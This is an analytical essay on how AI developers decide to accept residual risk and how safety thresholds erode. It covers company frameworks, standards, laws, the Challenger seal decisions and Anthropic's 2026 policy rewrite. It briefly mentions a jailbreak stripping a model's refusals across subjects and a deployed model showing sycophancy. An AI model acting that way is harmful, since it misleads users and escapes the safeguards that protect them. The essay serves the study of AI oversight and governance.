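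The developer has to set these numbers before launch because the arguments change afterwards. By then subscribers are used to the new model, and removing it would be a visible failure. Letting the engineer on duty order the rollback avoids waiting for a meeting. The record should also say which version the developer will return to and what is wrong with that version. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took about a day and restored a model with a milder form of the same fault.

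Close monitoring can require substantial extra compute. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports an overhead of about 20% for OpenAI's new monitoring. A trigger is useless for a downloadable model because the developer can't recall the copies. Whoever accepts the risk of such a model accepts it permanently and should demand much stronger evidence.

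The expiry date prevents an old acceptance from lasting by default. An acceptance made in May is based on the attackers and number of users at that time, and on the expectation that retraining will soon finish. Any expiry date can fail, because people renew records without reading them, as NASA did with its waivers. Restoring the previous model automatically when the acceptance expires helps, because anyone who wants to keep the new one must then ask for it and give a reason.

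### How developers assign the decision

The largest developers describe their decision structures in their safety frameworks, which cover only severe harms. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The 24,000 harmful answers a month and ordinary sycophancy would never reach the people these frameworks name.

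For severe harms, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards and the residual risk. The group then makes a recommendation to the chief executive, or somebody the chief executive designates, who decides whether to accept the risk and release the model. That person also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group. The board can reverse the decision.

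The group's role in practice is less clear. Under the 2025 text, the group was to make a recommendation on every deployment the text covered, but in November 2026 OpenAI wrote that its decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the group. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times had reported in August that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks, which OpenAI disputes.

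OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, was published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements and uses a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. If the residual risk is above the acceptable level, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further safeguards, and the rule as written has no exceptions. If the risk is acceptable, the company records why, along with foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Those conditions could serve the same purpose as the triggers in the invented record if they are specific enough for someone to notice when they occur.

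Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, bases the decision on Risk Reports. Internal experts draft a report on the company's models every three to six months, and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy's implementation, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the board's members, receive the report and the decision afterwards. At least 200 employees get an unredacted copy.

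Marginal risk is the risk a release adds, given what other systems already make possible. A developer can argue that its model adds little because a rival's model already offers the same dangerous help. If this argument plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, the report needs higher approval, from both the board and the Trust. Anthropic must also describe how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and acknowledge when a model poses a large risk in absolute terms.

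The requirement for more senior approval when marginal risk plays a "major" role in a decision is the best feature of Anthropic's policy, because almost any developer except the most reckless can argue from marginal risk. The rule has a gap, because the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people whose authority it limits, also interprets the policy and so may judge whether the role was "major". OpenAI may relax its safeguards after confirming that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without similar ones, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. A developer could adopt both Anthropic's approval requirement and OpenAI's limit on how far standards can fall.

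The two companies also differ over benefits. Anthropic's reports must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, which is a compensatory rule. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Its leadership decides what is sufficient, so benefits can influence the decision without being stated, even though the test sounds stricter than Anthropic's. Anthropic at least has to state the trade-off it is making.

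Before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, somebody had to conclude that its safeguards were good enough for three kinds of risk. According to the safety report quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI judged that the model met its Critical threshold in cybersecurity and its High threshold for biological and chemical weapons. It was also the first model OpenAI released to the public that met the High threshold for AI self-improvement.

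Google publishes less about who decides. Its *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) names a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases. A separate council of senior Google managers and Alphabet board members complements it. In an earlier version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind (2025) required a corporate governance body to approve a safety case before a model with dangerous capabilities became generally available. The current version, 3.1 of April 2026, added a section on governance. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes this section as thin and too reliant on internal judgement.

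Meta's 2025 framework, which its Advanced AI Scaling Framework replaced in April 2026, tied the decision to the risk left after safeguards. If a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, Meta would stop developing it. If the model gave significant help but not enough to carry out such an attack, Meta would keep it inside the company until safeguards lowered the risk. The rule left little room for exceptions, but the outcome depended heavily on who decided whether help was "significant".

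### How the frameworks score

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared what twelve companies had promised. They drew up 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework on each criterion from 0%, for no mention, to 100%. A firm commitment scored higher than a phrase like "may consider". One researcher scored each criterion first, and two others then reviewed all the scores for consistency. The governance score covers who decides, who challenges and audits the decision, and what the company discloses:

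| | Overall | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 54% | 75% |

The last row describes a hypothetical company that copied the strongest commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion. It would score almost four times the median on governance, so companies could improve their decision structures a great deal by adopting commitments others have already made. It would score only 39% on risk analysis, which suggests that good methods are still missing there.

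The median score among the twelve companies for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. Seven companies scored 0% on internal audit. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and it was often unclear who made the final decision or held a veto.

These scores are for documents, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it promises. They mention that xAI released its model Grok 4 without the safety report its framework had led people to expect. Their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. Some scores are also out of date, because Stelling and colleagues assessed Anthropic's policy before its rewrite in February 2026 and Google DeepMind's framework before it gained its governance section. The new Anthropic policy adds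 the approval rule for marginal risk but drops the earlier commitment to keep risk acceptable whatever competitors do, so it isn't obvious whether its score would rise or fall.

### What standards and laws require

Medical device makers have the most developed rules on residual risk. Under the international standard ISO 14971, a manufacturer sets its criteria for acceptable risk in a plan and then reduces each risk, preferably by changing the design. If a risk still fails the criteria and can't practicably be reduced further, the manufacturer may examine whether the medical benefits outweigh it. If the evidence doesn't show that they do, and the manufacturer can't change the device or its intended use, the risk remains unacceptable.

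ISO 14971 thus allows benefits to justify missing a threshold, but only after the manufacturer has tried to reduce the risk. The benefit must be an improvement in health or patient care, so higher sales or a faster launch don't count, and the patient who bears the risk usually also receives the benefit. In these ways it differs from the trade that most of the arguments for thresholds oppose, though the two look similar. The unfiltered candidate, at 3.4%, would have failed at the risk-reduction step because a practicable safeguard existed.

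The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, is voluntary and sets no acceptable level of risk. It recommends that an organisation decide explicitly whether deployment should proceed, document the residual risks to users and business customers, and make its executives responsible for decisions about risk. It also recommends that, if a system presents catastrophic risks, the organisation safely stop development and deployment until it can manage them.

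Article 9(5) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, add safeguards against those they can't eliminate, and give users the information and training they need. The provider must then be able to judge the remaining risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. A chatbot isn't automatically a high-risk system, so this article may not apply to the invented release.

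The EU code for general-purpose AI requires a developer to give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification before putting one of the most advanced models on the market. The developer must explain why the model's large-scale risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. It must also explain how it made the decision. This is why OpenAI's governance framework contains nearly the same commitment. Of all these texts, the code comes closest to requiring a risk acceptance record, though only for large-scale risks.

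California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on companies' promises. Large developers must publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model. Stelling and colleagues note that the penalty for a violation can reach $1 million, but that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A vague framework is safer for the company under such a law because it is harder to violate.

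New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended version dropped that ban and, like California's law, requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents. It gives them 72 hours to report a serious incident. Under the ban, a court might have had to decide whether a particular residual risk was reasonable. Under both states' current laws, the developer makes that judgement, and regulators mainly check whether it followed its published framework.

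### Judging several risks together

ISO 14971 and the AI Act require a judgement on overall risk, and Anthropic's reports must include one, but none of them provides a formula. One obstacle is that risks come in different units. The invented developer can add up money lost to scams, but it can't add a leaked medical record to a lost pension without deciding how many dollars the record is worth. NIST describes residual risk as the "sum of all unmitigated risks", which requires such conversions to have been made already.

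Even where the units match, there is still Huemer's problem that individually acceptable risks can be too large together. If the developer has four products, each with a $150,000 limit and expected fraud losses of $120,000 a year, every product is within its limit, but together they are expected to cost victims $480,000 a year. The simplest remedy is to keep a register of all the acceptance records in force and require the next person accepting a risk to read it first.

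Risks can also share a cause. Suppose a model has ten kinds of serious harm, each with a 1% chance of occurring this year. If they are independent, there is about a 10% chance that at least one occurs, and only a 0.4% chance of two or more. If all ten occur whenever a shared safeguard fails, and only then, there is a 1% chance of all ten at once. The expected number of harms is the same in both cases, but ten at once could overwhelm the people who have to respond. A single jailbreak that removes a model's refusals on every subject would be such a failure. Reviewers who judge cyberattacks, weapons and fraud separately can miss it, so they should also ask what would happen if each shared safeguard failed completely.

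Aviation regulators derived the limit for each failure from a target for the total. The target was no more than one catastrophic accident caused by system failures in ten million flight-hours. They assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an airliner has about 100 possible failures that could cause such an accident, and divided the target equally among them. This gives a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for each failure.

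An AI developer could set a yearly company-wide limit on harms it can count, such as fraud, and divide that limit among its products. This method doesn't work for the most severe harms, because nobody has a reliable list of the ways they could happen, let alone a probability for each. Someone still has to judge the total risk from these harms. The company's most senior people should make that judgement and record how they reached it and which of the accepted risks they would stop taking first.

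## Keeping thresholds in place under commercial and competitive pressure

By July, the hypothetical developer's acceptance record is about to expire. The retrained version is late, a rival has launched a better assistant, and the filtered candidate has run since May without a scandal. One manager wants to renew the record for another quarter, and another wants to test the retrained version on 1,000 requests instead of 10,000. Nobody proposes abolishing the 3.0% ceiling, but if the developer grants such requests often enough, the ceiling will block almost no releases.

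### The Challenger seals

The best-studied case of a limit weakening this way is the space shuttle Challenger, where the process began years before NASA's waivers of 1985. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets against burning gas, and the designers assumed that the gas would never damage them. After the second flight, in November 1981, engineers found that it had eroded one. Tests showed that a ring could lose more material than that and still seal, so the engineers treated the erosion as acceptable. Later flights brought deeper erosion, and then gas that got past the first of a joint's two rings. Each time, engineers analysed the new damage and widened the range they considered normal.

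The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She concluded from the archives that NASA's managers had mostly followed the safety rules, although many people had assumed they knowingly broke them to keep to the schedule. Each decision went through a formal review and looked reasonable next to the previous one. The limit moved because people compared each flight with the last few flights instead of the original design.

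Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission on the accident, criticized one of these steps. NASA had argued that a ring eroded to a third of the depth at which it would fail had a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that a safety factor is the spare strength of a part working as designed, and the design allowed no erosion.

On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying. The forecast was much colder than for any earlier launch, and cold makes rubber worse at sealing. NASA's managers disputed the evidence. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately. One of them told the head of engineering to put on his "management hat", and they reversed the advice. The engineer Roger Boisjoly later testified that the engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to show that it was safe.

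They had the data for a stronger case, but nobody at the meeting compared the flights with damaged rings to those without. All four flights with joints at 63°F (17°C) or colder had damaged rings, while only three of the 20 warmer flights did. If temperature made no difference, all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones only about 0.3% of the time.

Critics, including the sociologist Charles Perrow, object that Vaughan attributes to culture what was really an exercise of power. The events of the night before the launch support this objection. Boisjoly had not come to see the damage as normal. He had warned in writing six months earlier that a failed seal could kill the crew, and managers with a schedule to keep overruled him and his colleagues. Vaughan's account seems to explain the years of drift better, and Perrow's the final decision. Comparing every candidate with the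 original limit counters drift, but stopping an executive who knows the limit and overrides it requires someone the executive can't overrule.

### The same drift in AI testing

Testing time is the easiest safeguard to give up, because cutting it changes no written rule. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut some testers' time from months to days. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities had emerged only after two months of testing. OpenAI said that automation had made its testing more efficient.

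Using a smaller test is most harmful when unclear results count as a pass. A model with a true rate of 3.4% would then pass a test of 10,000 requests about 26% of the time and a test of 1,000 about 83% of the time. Under a non-inferiority test, the manager would gain nothing by making the test smaller.

A testing interval set in months can also become looser if models start to improve faster. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months so that teams wouldn't rush. It made this change openly, and the extra time may have improved the tests. But the research organisation METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to an Associated Press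 story published by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that pace, models change as much in six months as they used to in a year. A large rise in ability is a better trigger for testing, and Anthropic's policy uses that as well.

Exceptions turn into precedents because they usually go well. If the hypothetical developer had released the unfiltered candidate for six weeks, it would have expected about ten scam victims, while its yearly limit allows just under nine over a period that long. Nobody would notice one extra victim. The team could then cite six quiet weeks as evidence that 3.4% is harmless, although the weeks would have looked the same at a rate of 3.0%.

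Definitions in safety policies tend to change as models approach the thresholds. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to its ASL-3 Security Standard, the protections it requires against theft of its more dangerous models. The footnote, which had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, now excluded sophisticated insiders in general. Eight days later, the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. The change may have been sensible, since such insiders are very hard to stop, but because of the timing, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic was correcting the standard or retreating from it. In May and July 2026, Anthropic revised its thresholds for novel biological and chemical weapons and for automated research, each time "to better track the threat model of concern", an explanation that could apply to either a stricter threshold or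 a looser one.

OpenAI has changed its definitions too. In April 2025, it dropped persuasion from the dangers its Preparedness Framework tracks, because persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. It still has product rules against political manipulation, but persuasion tests can no longer trigger the framework's safeguards. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached the Critical level. It was rewriting the framework in August 2026, when it could no longer rule out from early tests that Astra had reached that level.

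Anthropic's policy of May 2025 put the burden of proof on showing that a model was safe enough, as NASA normally did. If the company could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution under this rule, but the approach worked badly for persuading anyone else to act. When it announced the policy's next major version, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it could no longer argue strongly that biological risks from its models were low, but couldn't show that they were high either. Even a long laboratory trial didn't settle the level of risk, partly because stronger models were available by the time it ended. Rivals and governments that want proof of danger before they act may therefore wait a long time.

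### The argument from competitors

Managers who want to relax a threshold have a better argument when a rival has already released a less safe model. The hypothetical developer expected the unfiltered candidate to lead to 35 more scam victims a year than the current model. Suppose 80% of the scammers involved could get the same help from another company. Holding the candidate back would then spare only seven people a year, and the developer would still give up the candidate's six-point gain in task success.

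Suppose that five developers are in this position. Each one correctly calculates that holding back alone would spare seven people. But if all five held back, the scammers would have no alternative, and 175 people would keep their money. This is a collective-action problem, in which individually sensible choices produce a result that most of the parties would reject.

Under the exception already mentioned, OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" the release, and may adjust safeguards only in the same area of capability. It must also judge that overall risk won't meaningfully increase, acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the rival, and share information to show that it does.

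The public acknowledgement is probably the most useful condition, because it makes the clause embarrassing to use. The requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the rival is easy to meet. If the rival blocked half of all requests for help with weapons and OpenAI blocked 99%, OpenAI could drop to 60% and still comply. Only the judgement about overall risk would prevent that, and OpenAI makes that judgement itself. The clause also doesn't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards once the rival improves.

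OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. This step involves no public announcement. A careless rival could therefore lower the standard a little at every review, even if OpenAI never uses the clause.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The May 2025 version repeated this. However, the commitment allowed an exception. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the 2024 version, quotes the start of a footnote covering the case where a rival passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own requirements, but it would acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

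Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, moved this consideration from a footnote to the centre of the policy. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what others do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" on its own.

| | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic promise | No training or deployment of potentially catastrophic models unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable | A set of safeguards that Anthropic expects to achieve alone, and stricter ones as advice to the industry |
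| If the safeguards aren't ready | Wait, or make the risk acceptable by other means | A promise to wait in two situations, both of which depend on competitors |
| If AI greatly speeds up AI research | At least enough security to stop thieves backed by a state | Ambitious security research, central records of AI development, alignment tests and reports with outside review |

Both situations concern a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines for now as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into a single year. In one situation, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the other, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can argue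 strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is where commercial pressure would be greatest. Under the 2025 policy, doubt about a model meant stronger safeguards, whereas under the new one, doubt about competitors may mean that neither promise applies, though Anthropic says it will use its best judgement. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but any company can do that, so the clarification gives outsiders no further commitment to hold it to.

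### The company's reasons and the critics' replies

Anthropic's main reason is the collective-action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company added that this had not yet happened. It also said that a single firm might be unable to meet some of the old requirements. The research institute RAND had judged that its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as models became more dangerous, but they had moved slowly.

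Another argument concerns honesty. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold could have forced very expensive safeguards or even a pause. So Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. This is a good reason to worry about thresholds with severe consequences and loosely defined tests. But Anthropic could also have kept the consequences and let someone else decide whether a model had reached the threshold.

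Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that Anthropic now has almost no meaningful commitments about which models it will release. It promises to make a good argument that a model is safe, but it judges that argument itself. *Anthropic’s updated Responsible Scaling Policy* made a similar complaint about the 2024 revision, objecting that Anthropic had replaced tests specified in advance with evidence that staff compile and send to a chief executive with a strong incentive to deploy.

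The critics seem right about what remains of the commitment. Anthropic seems right that a company won't keep a promise it considers impossible, but its own record suggests that promises can work when a company is able to keep them alone. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the old policy's first version. Anthropic also credits that policy with pushing it to build better filters against weapons requests, which was demanding but didn't depend on other companies. So a company could keep hard thresholds for what it can achieve alone and make only the rest depend on others. Anthropic does some of this in Version 3.0 by promising to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. But it also dropped the general duty to wait, which its argument didn't require.

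Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that competition can also raise standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Those companies usually take an interest in the practice. He admits that this "Race to the Top" works best for the leading company, but that being in the lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that if the best practices are still inadequate, rivals who copy Anthropic end up joining both races. Presumably, when a respected company loosens its policy, others also find it easier to loosen theirs.

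### Delays and fears in autumn 2026

*“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports nine decisions that Amodei said had hurt Anthropic commercially. The company first had its Mythos-class models in February 2026, but gave them only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence until June, when stronger safeguards were ready. Amodei thought Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. In October, the company said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. The four-month delay therefore used up about half of an eight-month lead in that one ability.

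On 30 November, Amodei announced more delays. Anthropic had paused the general release of some new models because its misuse filters did not yet meet the standard it wanted, and had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it improved monitoring. It had also delayed pretraining for its next model, the first and usually longest phase of training, by six weeks, from November to January. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, wrongly applied this delay to the model's release. According to Scripps News, Anthropic is using the time to move technical staff to safety work and to set up computing systems that better protect its models from theft.

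Amodei called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. Amodei estimates that American models are six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, 11 days after the company went public. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence that investors accepted the delay. It also notes that no outsider saw the original training date, and that new versions of Anthropic's main products had appeared on schedule earlier in November. But the company's share prospectus, filed in October, had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Anthropic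 very probably did postpone something.

By contrast, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. The article draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the two companies' internal debates. People with direct knowledge of what a release would mean said they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even at a cost, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

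Anonymous fears about a future decision don't show that anyone has made a bad one, but they are some evidence of which of the two Challenger accounts fits these companies. If danger had come to seem normal throughout the companies, their staff would be calm. Instead, employees are more alarmed than executives, which looks more like the night before the launch, when the people who knew the seals best could not stop the launch.

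The delays show that executives can hold back when they choose to. It is much less clear that a threshold forced them to. The paused releases are the closest to a clear example, since the launches waited because a safeguard fell short of a standard. But Anthropic has published neither the standard nor the filters' results. Amodei said only that the pretraining delay would continue if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. Outsiders can't tell what would satisfy it, and a company under more financial pressure might be satisfied sooner.

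### Changing a threshold legitimately

A developer sometimes has to change a threshold because tests improve and early guesses turn out wrong. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) argued that AI companies should treat their safety commitments like early versions of a product, releasing them quickly and revising them often, because waiting for mature methods could take decades. Karnofsky, who later led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, suggested that critics should worry less about missing rigour and more about how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the questions they leave open. This is reasonable, but a company that loosens a threshold may get no warning before an accident, whereas a product team gets complaints when a new version is worse.

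The most important safeguard is therefore that a developer should not loosen a threshold while a candidate that would benefit is waiting. Suppose the hypothetical developer finds that its grader has been counting harmless fraud warnings as scam letters. Correcting the labels lowers the unfiltered candidate's rate from 3.4% to 2.9%, but it also lowers the current model's rate from 2.0% to 1.6%. If the launch can't wait, a senior manager can grant an exception with an end date, and the developer can change the test properly afterwards. Stricter thresholds can take effect at once, because this safeguard is only needed when a threshold is loosened.

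Reviewers can also apply the proposed threshold to the last five candidates. If it would change only the current decision, they should be suspicious. To its credit, Anthropic rewrote its policy before reaching the levels where the old requirements would have been hardest to meet, which is better than rewriting it in the week of a launch. The timing of the May 2025 footnote is harder to defend.

A developer should also publish its reasons and a marked-up comparison of the old and new texts. Anthropic does this for most recent revisions, though its version history lists no such comparison for 3.0, the largest change. It issued five versions between February and July 2026, and comparing each one only with the previous version doesn't show how much the policy has changed overall. In version 3.0, for example, Anthropic promised unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance, but in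 3.4 it reduced this to at least 200 employees. Version 3.2 tightened the policy by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. A yearly comparison with the original text would make both loosening and tightening easier to see.

The people who approve a looser threshold should have no stake in the launch. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. At OpenAI, the company's leadership decides on changes, as it does on releases. Anthropic is stricter about outside reviewers of its risk reports, who may have no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationship with anyone who works there. The same rule would exclude the chief executive and probably most directors from decisions on threshold changes.

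Outsiders should review the change itself, but neither company requires this. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a check on whether it followed its own procedures, but not on whether the results were good. It must have a risk report reviewed by outsiders only if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information.

| Rule | Anthropic | OpenAI | What outsiders can verify |
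|---|---|---|---|
| No loosening during a live decision | No rule; a new version can take effect on the day it appears | No rule | Dates of new versions and launches, but not when the company first saw the test results |
| Published reasons and comparison | Yes, except a comparison for 3.0 | A list of changes and reasons in the 2025 version | Everything published, but not whether the reasons are the real ones |
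| Approval by people without a stake | Partly, through the board and the Trust | No | Who has the authority, but not what they discussed |
| Outside review of the change | Not required | Not required | Nothing, unless a reviewer publishes |

The EU's code of practice, which Google and both of these companies have signed, doesn't require someone without a stake to approve a change either.

Evaluators who work inside a company could fill some of these gaps. METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving came from internal data and interviews with staff, and no outsider could have worked it out from published documents. Anthropic has since brought in evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture with what it calls "employee-like access". Mowshowitz reports that the access falls short of that, partly because companies want to protect their trade secrets. But evaluators could check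 a threshold without seeing trade secrets if they had the dated text of the limit, the date of the first safety test on each candidate, and a list of the exceptions granted since.
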